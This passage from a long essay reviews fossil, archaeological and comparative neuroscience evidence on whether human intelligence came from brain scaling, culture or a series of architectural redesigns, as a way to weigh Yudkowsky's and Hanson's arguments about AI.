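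Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar answer in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, using 285 skulls, some of them about seven million years old. The hominin family tree, the dates and the body weights are all uncertain, so they ran each model 1,000 times, each time with a different plausible tree and set of values. Relative to body size, brains grew over time within species. The number of times a lineage had split made no significant difference, which counts against bursts of brain growth when new species formed. Growth was also faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. The results hardly changed when the researchers treated *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* as special cases. Body weight is the weakest part of the data, since 184 of the skulls had no associated estimate and the researchers had to assign each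 a value from the range for its species.

The acceleration agrees with an earlier analysis, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019). It also fits Yudkowsky's argument that hominin brains kept improving with no sign of diminishing returns. But an acceleration in brain size does not show that each added cubic centimetre brought as much ability as the last.

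Other researchers find that brain size changed less steadily. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, divided the record into steps of 100,000 years and found four phases: little change until 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change until 700,000 years ago, and growth until about 10,000 years ago. Tattersall also finds long periods without change in many regions, and doubts that a process within species can explain them. Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of models. Du and colleagues allowed at most one switch, so they did not test Gingerich's pattern of two periods of growth and two of little change.

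Whichever curve is right, it is too coarse to show individual redesigns. A step of 200,000 years covers about 8,000 generations, enough for nine mutations, each with a 3% advantage, to spread through a population one after another. A run of sudden improvements would therefore look smooth.

### Slower than selection could have managed

In Gingerich's data, brain volume grew over the long term at a rate of about 0.4 per million years, which multiplies it by 1.5 every million years. For a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres, that is a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. Gingerich estimates that the typical change from one generation to the next, up or down, was 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly 15 cubic centimetres, so almost all of these changes must have cancelled out.

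Du and colleagues compared the increase in brain size within lineages with the increase that selection of typical strength would produce. If selection of strength β acts on a trait whose capacity to respond is *e*, the trait grows by a factor of (1 + *e*β)ᵗ in *t* generations. They took β = 0.28, a typical value from studies of living populations, and *e* = 0.006%, an estimate from modern human brains. Over 300,000 years, or about 11,000 generations, the formula gives growth of 20%. Brain size within the fossil lineages grew more slowly than that in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues suspect that selection favoured bigger brains only intermittently, and that the optimal brain size changed slowly.

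These figures weaken one of Yudkowsky's arguments for better design, which is that humans would have evolved much sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make one. If brain size grows 20% every 300,000 years, it triples in about 1.8 million years. The actual increase took about three million. Stronger selection could have tripled brain size faster, but at the typical strength the gap between the two times is too small to need a special explanation.

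We still need to explain why the trend lasted. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026) cite a survey by the palaeontologist Gene Hunt of 251 traits in 53 fossil lineages. A sustained trend best described only 5% of cases, or 13% with more sensitive methods. Ben-Dor and Barkai argue that a cause of fixed size, such as one new food or one new ability, can explain a single shift but not two million years of change in the same direction. Such a long trend requires either many separate causes that happened to push the same way, or a problem that kept growing as hominins responded to it. A dense sequence of architectural insights would count as many separate causes, unless each insight somehow made the next more valuable.

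### The argument from the cost of brains

Yudkowsky does link brain growth to better design. His argument starts from the energy that brain tissue uses. An animal can use its energy in any organ, so selection should shift energy between organs until a little more would bring the same benefit in each. If extra energy did more good in the immune system than in the brain, individuals with slightly smaller brains would have more offspring.

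Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The brain should then shrink if more thinking is worth little, perhaps because the animal can already outwit the deer it hunts, or if extra neurons add little to thinking. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that extra thinking must have been worth a good deal, that extra neurons must have added a good deal of it, and that some improvements in the brain's algorithms increased the value of a larger brain. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

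A simple made-up model shows how far the argument goes. Suppose each unit of brain tissue does an amount *a* of thinking and costs *c*, and the benefit from a brain of size *n* is *w*√(*an*), where *w* is how much thinking is worth to the animal. The best size is the one at which another unit adds as much benefit as cost:

*n* = *w*²*a*/4*c*².

Making the tissue four times as efficient makes the best brain four times as large, as Yudkowsky says. But so does doubling the value of thinking, or halving the cost of tissue, with no new algorithm at all. (If the animal needed only a fixed amount of thinking, the best size would be that amount divided by *a*, and greater efficiency would shrink the brain.)

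Brain growth therefore shows that the balance of benefits and drawbacks shifted in favour of bigger brains, but not what shifted it. Yudkowsky assumes that algorithms were improving. If they were, his reasoning about their effect is sound, but that reasoning isn't evidence that they were. He does offer a reason why such improvements might have come one after another. A bigger brain makes each improvement in its algorithms more valuable, just as a million-dollar innovation that makes everything 1% more efficient is worth buying for a huge company but not for a small one. Better algorithms and bigger brains could therefore have reinforced each other.

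He is more cautious about why brains stopped growing. Big heads make childbirth dangerous, which might have capped brain size even if larger brains would have been useful. But some people have heads well above average size and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He infers that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in very recent evolution.

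### Cheaper energy and more to learn

The best-known explanations of brain growth that require no new algorithm concern food. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a richer diet let hominins manage with smaller guts, which, like brains, use a lot of energy, and that this left more energy for their brains. Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking had much the same effect by making food easier to digest. In the model above, both changes reduce the burden of maintaining brain tissue.

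Neither explanation is secure. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared 100 mammal species in 2011 and found that those with bigger brains did not tend to have smaller guts. Wrangham links cooking to *Homo erectus*, but consistent evidence of controlled fire comes only from the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago. Cooking could have helped with the second of Gingerich's two periods of brain growth, but it is harder to connect with the first. It is also a single change, so by Ben-Dor and Barkai's reasoning it should have raised brain size only once. They favour a cause that kept intensifying, the decline of large prey, which would have left hominins hunting smaller animals.

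Culture could have increased the value of thinking. The more a group knows, the more a young hominin gains from a brain that can learn it, and the more the group may then discover. Püschel and colleagues note that such a feedback, whether it involved culture, technology, language or social life, would produce faster growth in later species. It is one example of the kind of growing problem Ben-Dor and Barkai look for, and it would be enough for Hanson's view. But better algorithms could also have been part of the loop.

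Some of the change may have happened without selection for bigger brains. Yogev Israeli (2026), in the Hebrew article *The brain grew and the face shrank*, reported an analysis of dozens of fossil skulls in which chance mutations, biological constraints and the protection of culture played a much larger role than researchers had assumed. Du and colleagues had also considered chance, because the growth they measured was slow enough for it, but thought it hard to reconcile with such a consistent upward trend.

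### A model without direct selection for brain size

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) takes the idea of constraint further by modelling females whose genes control how they divide their energy at each age between the brain, the ovarian follicles that determine fertility, and the rest of the body. The brain uses energy but builds skill, which the females use to get energy from four kinds of challenge: foraging alone, foraging with a partner, outwitting another individual, and outwitting another pair with a partner.

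Starting from ancestors with brains and bodies of australopithecine size, the model evolves adult brains of about 1.3 kilograms, the average for modern women, in the equivalent of about 3.4 million years. González-Forero matched the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species by changing only the mix of challenges, how partners' skills combine, and how quickly the returns to learning diminish. Brains reached human size when individuals met many challenges alone and kept benefiting from further learning. More cooperation favoured smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skill. Competition could set off an arms race in brain size, but the resulting brains needed too much energy to last.

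In the main result, brains grew without any direct selection for their size, where "direct" refers to a trait's effect on reproduction when all other traits stay the same. The model rules out direct selection on brain size by making fertility depend only on follicles and keeping survival constant. But a bigger brain brings in energy that later grows follicles, and when González-Forero counted such indirect effects, selection did at first favour bigger brains at every age.

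The model matters more to Yudkowsky's argument because the environment and the returns to learning had to change for brains to grow, while the energy use and efficiency of brain tissue stayed the same. González-Forero suggests that learning remained useful because each generation could draw on accumulated knowledge. But the model doesn't include culture, only a curve relating skill to the energy it brings in. A more general mind, able to apply its knowledge to more situations, might have changed that curve in the same way. The outcome also depends heavily on the starting point, and with some ancestral genes, brains shrank to nothing under the same conditions. González-Forero says the model illustrates why human-sized brains could have evolved but doesn't establish why they did.

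### What a skull preserves

Fossils offer little direct evidence of better brain design. Bruner (2026) explains in *Early humans and computational paleoneurology* that a cast of the inside of a skull shows the brain's volume and some of the folds on its surface, but not much else. Even a change in the brain's overall shape may only reflect a change in the skull around it. Shifts in the proportions of different parts of the cortex are better evidence about the brain, if researchers can identify them from faint impressions of its folds. Connections and cell types, where Yudkowsky's algorithmic improvements would mostly lie, leave no trace in fossils.

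Two studies have nonetheless found signs of reorganisation. In *The Primitive Brain of Early Homo* (2021), Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues concluded that the earliest *Homo* still had frontal lobes laid out like an ape's, and that the human layout appeared between 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. Brains were also growing fastest then, relative to the rate Du and colleagues expected, so the new layout could be a redesign, a side effect of enlargement or some of both. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz found in 2018 that *Homo sapiens* brains were modern in size 300,000 years ago but longer and lower than ours. The rounder modern shape developed gradually and was complete only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Brains could evidently change without growing, but a gradual change of shape does not look like a series of powerful insights.

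### A million and a half years of handaxes

For most of the record, hominin technology doesn't show the series of leaps we might expect if each redesign made hominins much more capable. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old. From about 2.6 million years ago, makers of Oldowan tools knocked sharp flakes off cobbles. Acheulean toolmakers began shaping stones into handaxes about 1.75 million years ago, and people were still making handaxes around 1.5 million years later. Over those roughly 60,000 generations, the average brain grew by more than 80% on Gingerich's trend.

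Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, put numbers on this. They used records of toolmaking from 100 archaeological sites, which they describe in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*. For each technology they noted which of 33 techniques the makers used. To find out how complex tools can get without knowledge that builds up over generations, they scored the tools of other primates, the work of people with no training in stone-knapping, and flakes struck at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

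| Period | Steps in making a tool | Compared with tools made without cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within the same range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlapping, slightly above at most |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Often far above |

The new methods included the Levallois technique, in which the maker strikes off many small flakes to prepare a block of stone and then detaches a finished tool with a single blow. Toolmakers also began fixing stone blades to handles. Some used adhesives that needed careful heating, as *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes, so making one tool might require knowledge of stone, wood, resin and fire.

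Hanson's cultural threshold predicts something close to this pattern of very little change for over a million years, followed by a rapid rise. But the rise began soon after the start of Gingerich's second period of brain growth, about 700,000 years ago. Culture may have driven the growth, or a change in the brain may have made the culture possible, and the dates are too imprecise to show which came first. If it was a change in the brain, the tools suggest one important change rather than a dense sequence.

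Another limitation of Paige and Perreault's measure is that it records only whether a technique was present, so a maker who used one technique fifty times with great care scores the same as one who used it once. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, on the site of Jaljulia in Israel, describes a wide variety of methods among people who still made handaxes. Other measures show change at different times. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that the length of cutting edge obtained from a given weight of stone rose sharply between the Oldowan and the Middle Palaeolithic (the period of the Neanderthals) and then levelled off. Stone blades shrank fastest in the last 50,000 years or so, and the greatest distance people moved stone grew about a hundredfold over the whole record. These measures share no single turning point, so the record looks more like Hanson's toolbox than like a general improvement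 in thinking that improved every skill at once.

### The dispute over a late revolution

The archaeologist Richard Klein makes the boldest claim for a single architectural change. He argues that a mutation about 50,000 years ago rewired the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. Art, ornaments, finely worked bone tools and fishing seemed to become common at about that time, and people soon spread across the world. Brains had long since reached their modern size, so rewiring would explain why fossil skulls show no change at that time. If Klein is right, one genetic change improved many unrelated skills, which would make it a powerful architectural insight.

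Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They argued that archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of modern humans in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. In Africa, blades, ground pigment, bone tools and long-distance exchange had appeared tens of thousands of years earlier, and some more than 200,000 years earlier. They had also appeared at different times and places, which would be unexpected if a single mutation had made them all possible.

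Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will went further in *The Revolution That Still Isn't* (2023). They found neither a complete package of modern behaviour at any date nor a steady accumulation across Africa. Innovations appeared and disappeared at different times in different regions. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that the complexity of their technology depended largely on how many people there were and how well their groups were connected.

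Klein's theory also does not easily explain why everyone alive today has these abilities. Some African populations began to diverge well over 50,000 years ago, so a later mutation would have had to spread between them and replace the older variant everywhere. That is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that the abilities originated before the populations diverged.

If the origin was earlier, a powerful change in the brain could have had little effect on tools for a long time. Tools can lag far behind ability. The people who painted caves 30,000 years ago were presumably about as clever as people today, yet nobody farmed for another 20,000 years. Hunter-gatherers also make much of their equipment from wood, hide and fibre, which seldom survive. But if the lag can be that long, almost any date for a mental breakthrough is compatible with almost any sequence of tools, and a sudden advance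 in technology can no longer count as evidence for an architectural insight.

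## Comparing brains: larger versions of an old design, or new designs?

Researchers can count neurons and trace their connections in living species and donated human brains, but not in fossils. If human intelligence came from new designs, comparing human brains with those of other apes should reveal some of them.

### Counting neurons

Textbooks used to say that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls that none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could name a source for these numbers.

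Researchers usually counted brain cells by cutting the tissue into thin slices, counting the cells in small samples and multiplying up. That works badly for a whole brain, because neurons are much denser in some regions than in others. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided this problem in 2005 with the isotropic fractionator, a method that uses detergent to dissolve everything in the brain except the cell nuclei. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a few drops of the well-stirred liquid is enough to estimate the total number of cells. A stain that attaches mainly to the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells are neurons. The method destroys all information about where the cells were and how they were connected.

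By this method, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. The figure comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out the four counts, which range from 79 to 95 billion, and calculated that the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later counted 62 to 72 billion in five elderly women. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure. This uncertainty hardly affects a comparison between species whose brains differ threefold, but it limits how precisely anyone can say that the human brain fits a rule.

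### The human brain as a large primate brain

These rules relate a brain's mass *M* to its number of neurons *N* by a power law, *M* ∝ *N*ᵏ. Among rodents *k* is about 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. Among primates *k* is about 1.06, so it is only 11 times as heavy. Rodents with more neurons also have larger neurons on average (including all their branches), while primate neurons stay about the same size. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion neurons, while the 75-gram brain of the capybara, a giant rodent, has only 1.6 billion.

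Herculano-Houzel derived these rules from data that excluded humans, then used them to predict the contents of a 1.5-kilogram brain.

| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cortex's share of all neurons | 17% | 27% | 19% |

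A rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person. The human total is unremarkable for a primate, at 92% of the predicted number. The five women's brains averaged 1.29 kilograms, for which the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons, and their average of 67 billion was 17% below that. The human cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and thought, has over a third fewer neurons than predicted. Estimates for the cortex vary widely, however, and *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, cites three studies in which individual counts ranged from about 7 to 32 billion. Still, none of the averages suggests that humans have more neurons than expected for a primate with a brain that large.

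The human brain also uses an ordinary amount of energy for its number of neurons. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons and found that energy use per neuron was almost the same in mice, rats, squirrels, monkeys, baboons and humans, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. This bears on Yudkowsky's argument that more efficient thinking made larger brains worth having. If thinking did become more efficient, each neuron would have had to do more useful work for the same energy, which neither cell counts nor glucose measurements could detect.

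The harder problem for the scaling view is that the difference in neuron counts seems too small to explain the difference in ability. Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion, so humans have about three times as many. She points out that gorillas also have about three times as many as baboons. Yet gorillas don't surpass baboons by nearly as much as humans surpass gorillas. She answers that neurons work in combination, so ability may grow exponentially with their number, and may jump when the number passes some critical point. That could be true, but it is an extra assumption. It also makes the scaling view harder to distinguish from its rivals, since Hanson's account also relies on a threshold, in his case a cultural one.

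### Where did the primate rule come from?

If the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, we also need to explain what made primate brains so easy to scale up. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species from six groups of mammals. In five of the groups, including rodents, elephants' relatives and hoofed animals, the mass of the cortex grows as the number of its neurons raised to a power of about 1.7. In primates, the sixth group, the exponent is about 1.1. Most likely, the rule shared by the other five groups is ancestral, and early primates underwent a change that nearly stopped neurons from getting bigger as the cortex gained more of them.

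Whether this was an architectural insight is debatable. It would have done little for a small primate, whose brain had few neurons in any case. It mattered because it made later growth practical, and that growth helped with every task that benefits from more neurons. In that respect it is more like a cheaper way to make computer chips than a better program. It is also old. Primates and rodents separated about 90 million years ago, and a single change in the tens of millions of years that followed is far from a dense sequence.

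Larger primate brains are also not wired exactly like small ones. As the cortex gains neurons, a smaller proportion of them send fibres to distant regions, so the network becomes more local. A tenfold increase in neurons brings only about a sevenfold increase in those with long-range connections. Some of what looks like redesign in the human brain may therefore be a consequence of its size, which makes scale and architecture harder to separate.

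### Elephants and whales

Humans do not have the largest brains, which is an obvious objection to explaining intelligence by scale. The traditional reply was that intelligence depends on brain size relative to body size, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* describes how this fails even among primates. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, yet gorillas are better thinkers.

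Herculano-Houzel replied that elephants and whales have big brains with few neurons, and predicted that humans would turn out to have more neurons than any other animal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014). However, 97.5% of those neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, among other things. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but only a third as many neurons. Speaking to Luke Muehlhauser for *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), she suggested that elephants need the huge cerebellum to control their trunks, and concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex is what limits an animal's intelligence.

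That is a sensible revision, but it was made after the total had given the wrong answer for the elephant, so the elephant can't count as evidence for it. Whales were a fairer test. Researchers had estimated from brain slices that the minke whale has 13 billion cortical neurons, the harbour porpoise 15 billion and the pilot whale over 37 billion, more than twice the human figure. Herculano-Houzel's group predicted from the brains of hoofed animals, the whales' closest relatives, that even the pilot whale would have only about 3 billion.

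For *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) obtained a brain from Icelandic whalers, divided the cortex of its right half into 148 blocks and counted the neurons in each. Doubled, the total came to 3.2 billion, a quarter of the earlier estimate and close to the number predicted beforehand from the rule for hoofed animals. This is one animal, and the pilot whale would be a harder test.

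The scaling view therefore survives its best-known counterexamples, provided that "scale" means the number of neurons in the cortex. By that measure humans are ahead of every animal counted so far, though they have only about twice as many as gorillas and orangutans. Body size is another reason for caution in treating these counts as a measure of intelligence. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calculates that body size alone accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals, and about 90% among primates. Some of the extra neurons in big animals are presumably related to body size rather than intelligence.

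### What is different about a human brain?

Counting neurons can't rule out reorganisation, because the human brain could fit the primate rule perfectly and still be organised in a new way. Muehlhauser raised this possibility with Herculano-Houzel, citing an analysis by Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo in which the component most closely tied to brain size explained only 25.8% of the variation in primate brain structure. She reasonably saw no conflict with her rules, which describe how much tissue a given number of neurons takes up. One region can grow faster than another while both obey them.

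The most disputed candidate is the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning and self-control. Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found no relative expansion in humans, whose prefrontal region has about 8% of the cortex's neurons, as in other primates (reported in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, 2016). Chad Donahue and colleagues did find an expansion in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (2018). The prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter, where the cell bodies are, was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. For the white matter beneath it, made up of connecting fibres, the ratios were 2.4 and 1.7.

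Much of this disagreement comes from where each team drew the boundary. Gabi and colleagues counted only what lies in front of a simple landmark, which leaves out part of the human prefrontal cortex. Donahue and colleagues relied on maps of the cortex's areas. Even by their figures, prefrontal grey matter has grown by only a fifth relative to a chimpanzee's. The increase in connections is more interesting, because a change of design would most likely show in the wiring.

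The best evidence for new wiring comes from the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres involved in language that links the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. James Rilling and colleagues reported in 2008 that in humans it reaches far into the middle temporal gyrus, a region involved in word meaning, and that this branch was much smaller or absent in chimpanzees and macaques. Nicole Eichert and colleagues tested in 2020 whether growth alone could explain the difference. They aligned the brains of the three species using landmarks on the cortex, predicted where the bundle would end in humans if the surface had only stretched, and found that the real bundle extended further.

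For some years, only humans appeared to have this connection. Then Yannick Becker and colleagues scanned the brains of dead chimpanzees, both wild and captive, at much higher resolution and found it there too. Their *Long arcuate fasciculus in wild and captive chimpanzees* (2025) describes the connection as weaker than in humans and argues that evolution strengthened an existing pathway. Strengthening one pathway could still have had large effects if language depends on it. Such a change fits Yudkowsky's description of modest changes to an old design better than it fits a series of inventions.

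### The same cells, used slightly differently

Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared the neurons themselves in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (2023). They measured which genes were active in individual cells from the middle temporal gyrus of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Cells of the same type have similar patterns of gene activity, so the method shows which types each species has and how common they are.

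Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had nearly the same cell types, in similar proportions and similar layers. The large shift in proportions was between the apes, including humans, and the two monkey species, so it probably predates the human line. Gene activity in neurons had changed faster in the human lineage than in the other apes, but only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity unique to humans. Jorstad and colleagues concluded that relatively few cellular and molecular changes set the adult human cortex apart.

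The study covered one region of the adult brain, and a list of cell types does not show how the cells are connected. Alexander Starr and Hunter Fraser later reported, in 2025, that one of the most common types of neuron in the outer layers of the cortex, which carries signals between cortical areas, evolved unusually fast in humans. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues had already found a physical difference in recordings from large cortical neurons in ten mammal species. Nine of the species had about the same number of ion channels (the pores that carry electrical signals) in a given volume of cortex, but humans had far fewer. Having fewer channels might save energy for other uses, or change how each neuron combines its inputs. The sample included no other apes, though, so the change may be older than our species.

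Claims of new cell types need particular care because features often look unique until researchers examine more species. In 2020 researchers described a kind of inhibitory neuron, deep in the brain, that appeared to exist only in primates. A later search found the same class in pigs and ferrets.

Together, these comparisons are evidence against the idea that the human brain contains major new parts. They are compatible with either a few influential adjustments or hundreds of minor ones, and the genetic evidence is better suited to telling these apart.

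### Are the parts already in a mouse?

Jacob Cannell, who has written for years about brains as a guide to AI, goes further. In an online argument in 2023, he maintained that a mouse brain has all the core components of a human brain, on a smaller scale. He thinks evolution found a general-purpose learning system long ago, and that primates added little except settings that work better in larger brains. He attributes the difference between humans and other animals to language and culture, which give each person access to what thousands of earlier lives have learned. In his view, a human raised by animals would be just a smart animal. He argues that the transition was abrupt but could happen only once, and that AI has already gained its benefits by training on human writing.

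He is mostly right about the list of parts. The review *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* states that almost all the structures and cell types found in mice also occur in primates, but that the differences between species are substantial.

His case for a general-purpose learner depends on cortical uniformity, the idea that the cortex repeats one basic circuit everywhere and that each area's job depends on its inputs. In its simplest form, the idea is wrong. A well-known 1980 study reported about 147,000 neurons under every square millimetre of cortex in several species, but Herculano-Houzel's group later found at least threefold variation among primates, and *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* describes zones with different proportions of neurons even within a mouse. The claim that matters for learning,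 that an area's job depends on its inputs, has better support. In experiments on newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes into the brain's hearing pathway. The auditory cortex developed some of the organisation of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less sharply than usual.

Thane Ruthenis, Cannell's main opponent in the exchange, accepted most of this, agreeing that the brain learns most of its skills from scratch and that its learning rules may be simple. But he argued that what a brain learns includes methods of thinking, and that only some combinations of architecture, size and experience let it learn a fully general method. He thought general intelligence was close to all-or-nothing and that AI systems had yet to reach it. Another participant suggested that evolution had found a series of insights into generality, one separating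 an ordinary mammal brain enlarged to human size from a primate brain of that size, and another separating that primate brain from a real human brain. Both steps could have happened even if culture produced much of the rest of human intelligence.

The primate packing rule is some evidence for the first of those steps, although it reduced the resources each neuron needs rather than making thought more general. The second step has no comparable evidence. Ruthenis asked what kind of animal evolution had to reach before brain growth alone could produce general intelligence. Cannell replied that there was no such group, because birds, whales and even octopuses had arrived at similar solutions.

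In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues transplanted human cells that develop into glia into newborn mice. The human cells spread through the animals' brains, and the mice learned several tasks faster than mice given cells from other mice. Cannell admitted that he would not have predicted this result, and suggested that faster learning might use more energy than it is worth to a mouse. The result still suggests that human cells differ in ways that matter for learning, even in a brain of unchanged size. But without a comparison using chimpanzee cells, nobody can tell how much of the improvement is specific to human cells.

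### Five transitions, twice over

If the last six million years contain few clear redesigns, the longer history of nervous systems may contain more. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein proposed five transitions, which they define as changes in how information flows through a nervous system that open up kinds of thinking which could not have evolved before. In *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), the entrepreneur Max Bennett followed the ancestors of humans, asked what each new brain could do, and arrived at a different five. The dates below for Barron and colleagues' transitions are rough estimates from fossils and living relatives.

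| Barron, Halina and Klein | Approximate date | Bennett | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: a net of neurons with no centre, as in jellyfish | Over 600 million years ago | Steering: moving towards good things and away from bad ones | 600 million years ago |
| Centralised: signals come together in one place | 600 to 550 million years ago | Reinforcing: learning by trial and error | 500 million years ago |
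| Recurrent: signals loop back, so earlier results affect later processing | By 520 million years ago | Simulating: imagining actions before taking them | 200 million years ago |
| Laminated: many looping networks work side by side and exchange information | 500 to 200 million years ago, depending on what counts | Mentalising: modelling one's own mind and those of others | 15 million years ago |
| Reflective: a brain can rearrange its own flow of information to suit the task | Within the last few million years | Speaking: sharing thoughts through language | 100,000 years ago |

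These are full architectural insights, and if the lists are right, evolution found several. But the gaps between the five on Bennett's list are roughly 100, 300, 185 and 15 million years, and each list has only one entry that clearly came after the split from chimpanzees.

The shrinking gaps at the end aren't good evidence of acceleration. People know more about recent ancestors than about ancient worms, and care more about what distinguishes them, so entries tend to be closer together near the end of any list that ends with humans. A list that ended with crows would presumably include several breakthroughs from the last fifty million years of bird evolution. The two lists also overlap only loosely, though both describe the same history. Barron and colleagues' first three entries were probably complete by about the time of Bennett's second. Bennett counts trial-and-error learning as a breakthrough,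 but it isn't a transition for Barron and colleagues, who deliberately avoid defining transitions by particular abilities. Both lists have five items, which reflects what makes a list readable more than how brains evolved.

A better approach is to let a statistical method choose the breaks. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, assembled neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, and used a model that could place a shift in the scaling rules anywhere on the family tree. The model's prior expectation was about ten shifts, but they found only four major ones in over 300 million years. Two are on the line to humans, at the origin of mammals and in monkeys and apes. The other two are at the origin of birds and in the group of land birds that includes songbirds, parrots, owls and hawks.

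Kverková and colleagues suggest that the first shift in each lineage may have had more to do with energy than with design. Mammals and birds are warm-blooded and burn a lot of energy anyway, so having more neurons added relatively little to the total. Birds and mammals have about twenty times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has half as many neurons as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs about as much as a coin.

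This method also has limits. Kverková and colleagues reported only shifts shared by more than three species, so their results could not have included a change unique to humans. A similar analysis by Sansalone and colleagues, which *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* summarises, also found that major changes were very rare and very old. But it looked at rates of change instead of scaling rules, and it found the changes in different groups, fowl and a broad group of mammals that includes primates, hoofed animals and carnivores. Some specialists also doubt that neuron numbers are the right measure of cognitive capacity, as Fessl reports in *Reptiles are the Real Bird Brains*. The finding that big shifts are rare looks fairly robust, but which shifts a study finds depends on what it measures.

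### Clever animals with other kinds of brain

Crows and parrots are the best evidence that evolution can reach high intelligence by more than one route. New Caledonian crows can, without training, fit short pieces together to make a tool long enough to reach food. In a 2017 experiment, ravens chose a tool they would need later and kept it for up to 17 hours, though critics think ordinary learning by association could explain this. None of these birds has a six-layered cortex like a mammal's. The corresponding part of their forebrain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of neurons and is very densely packed. Lewis's *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* gives figures of 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons for parrots, and about twice as many per gram as in monkeys.

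Biologists have long argued over whether birds and mammals inherited their advanced forebrain circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question by comparing cells and their development in chickens, mice and reptiles.

Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced when and where the neurons of certain sensory circuits form in chick, mouse and gecko embryos. The circuits do similar jobs in adults, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions, and follow different patterns of gene activity from early on. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits independently. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron and the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, but that excitatory neurons elsewhere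 in the pallium have diverged. Two regions of the chicken's pallium with separate origins became more alike as they developed. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the DNA switches that control each cell type, and also found that inhibitory neurons match closely while excitatory ones vary. Some bird neurons resembled those in the deep layers of a mammal's cortex.

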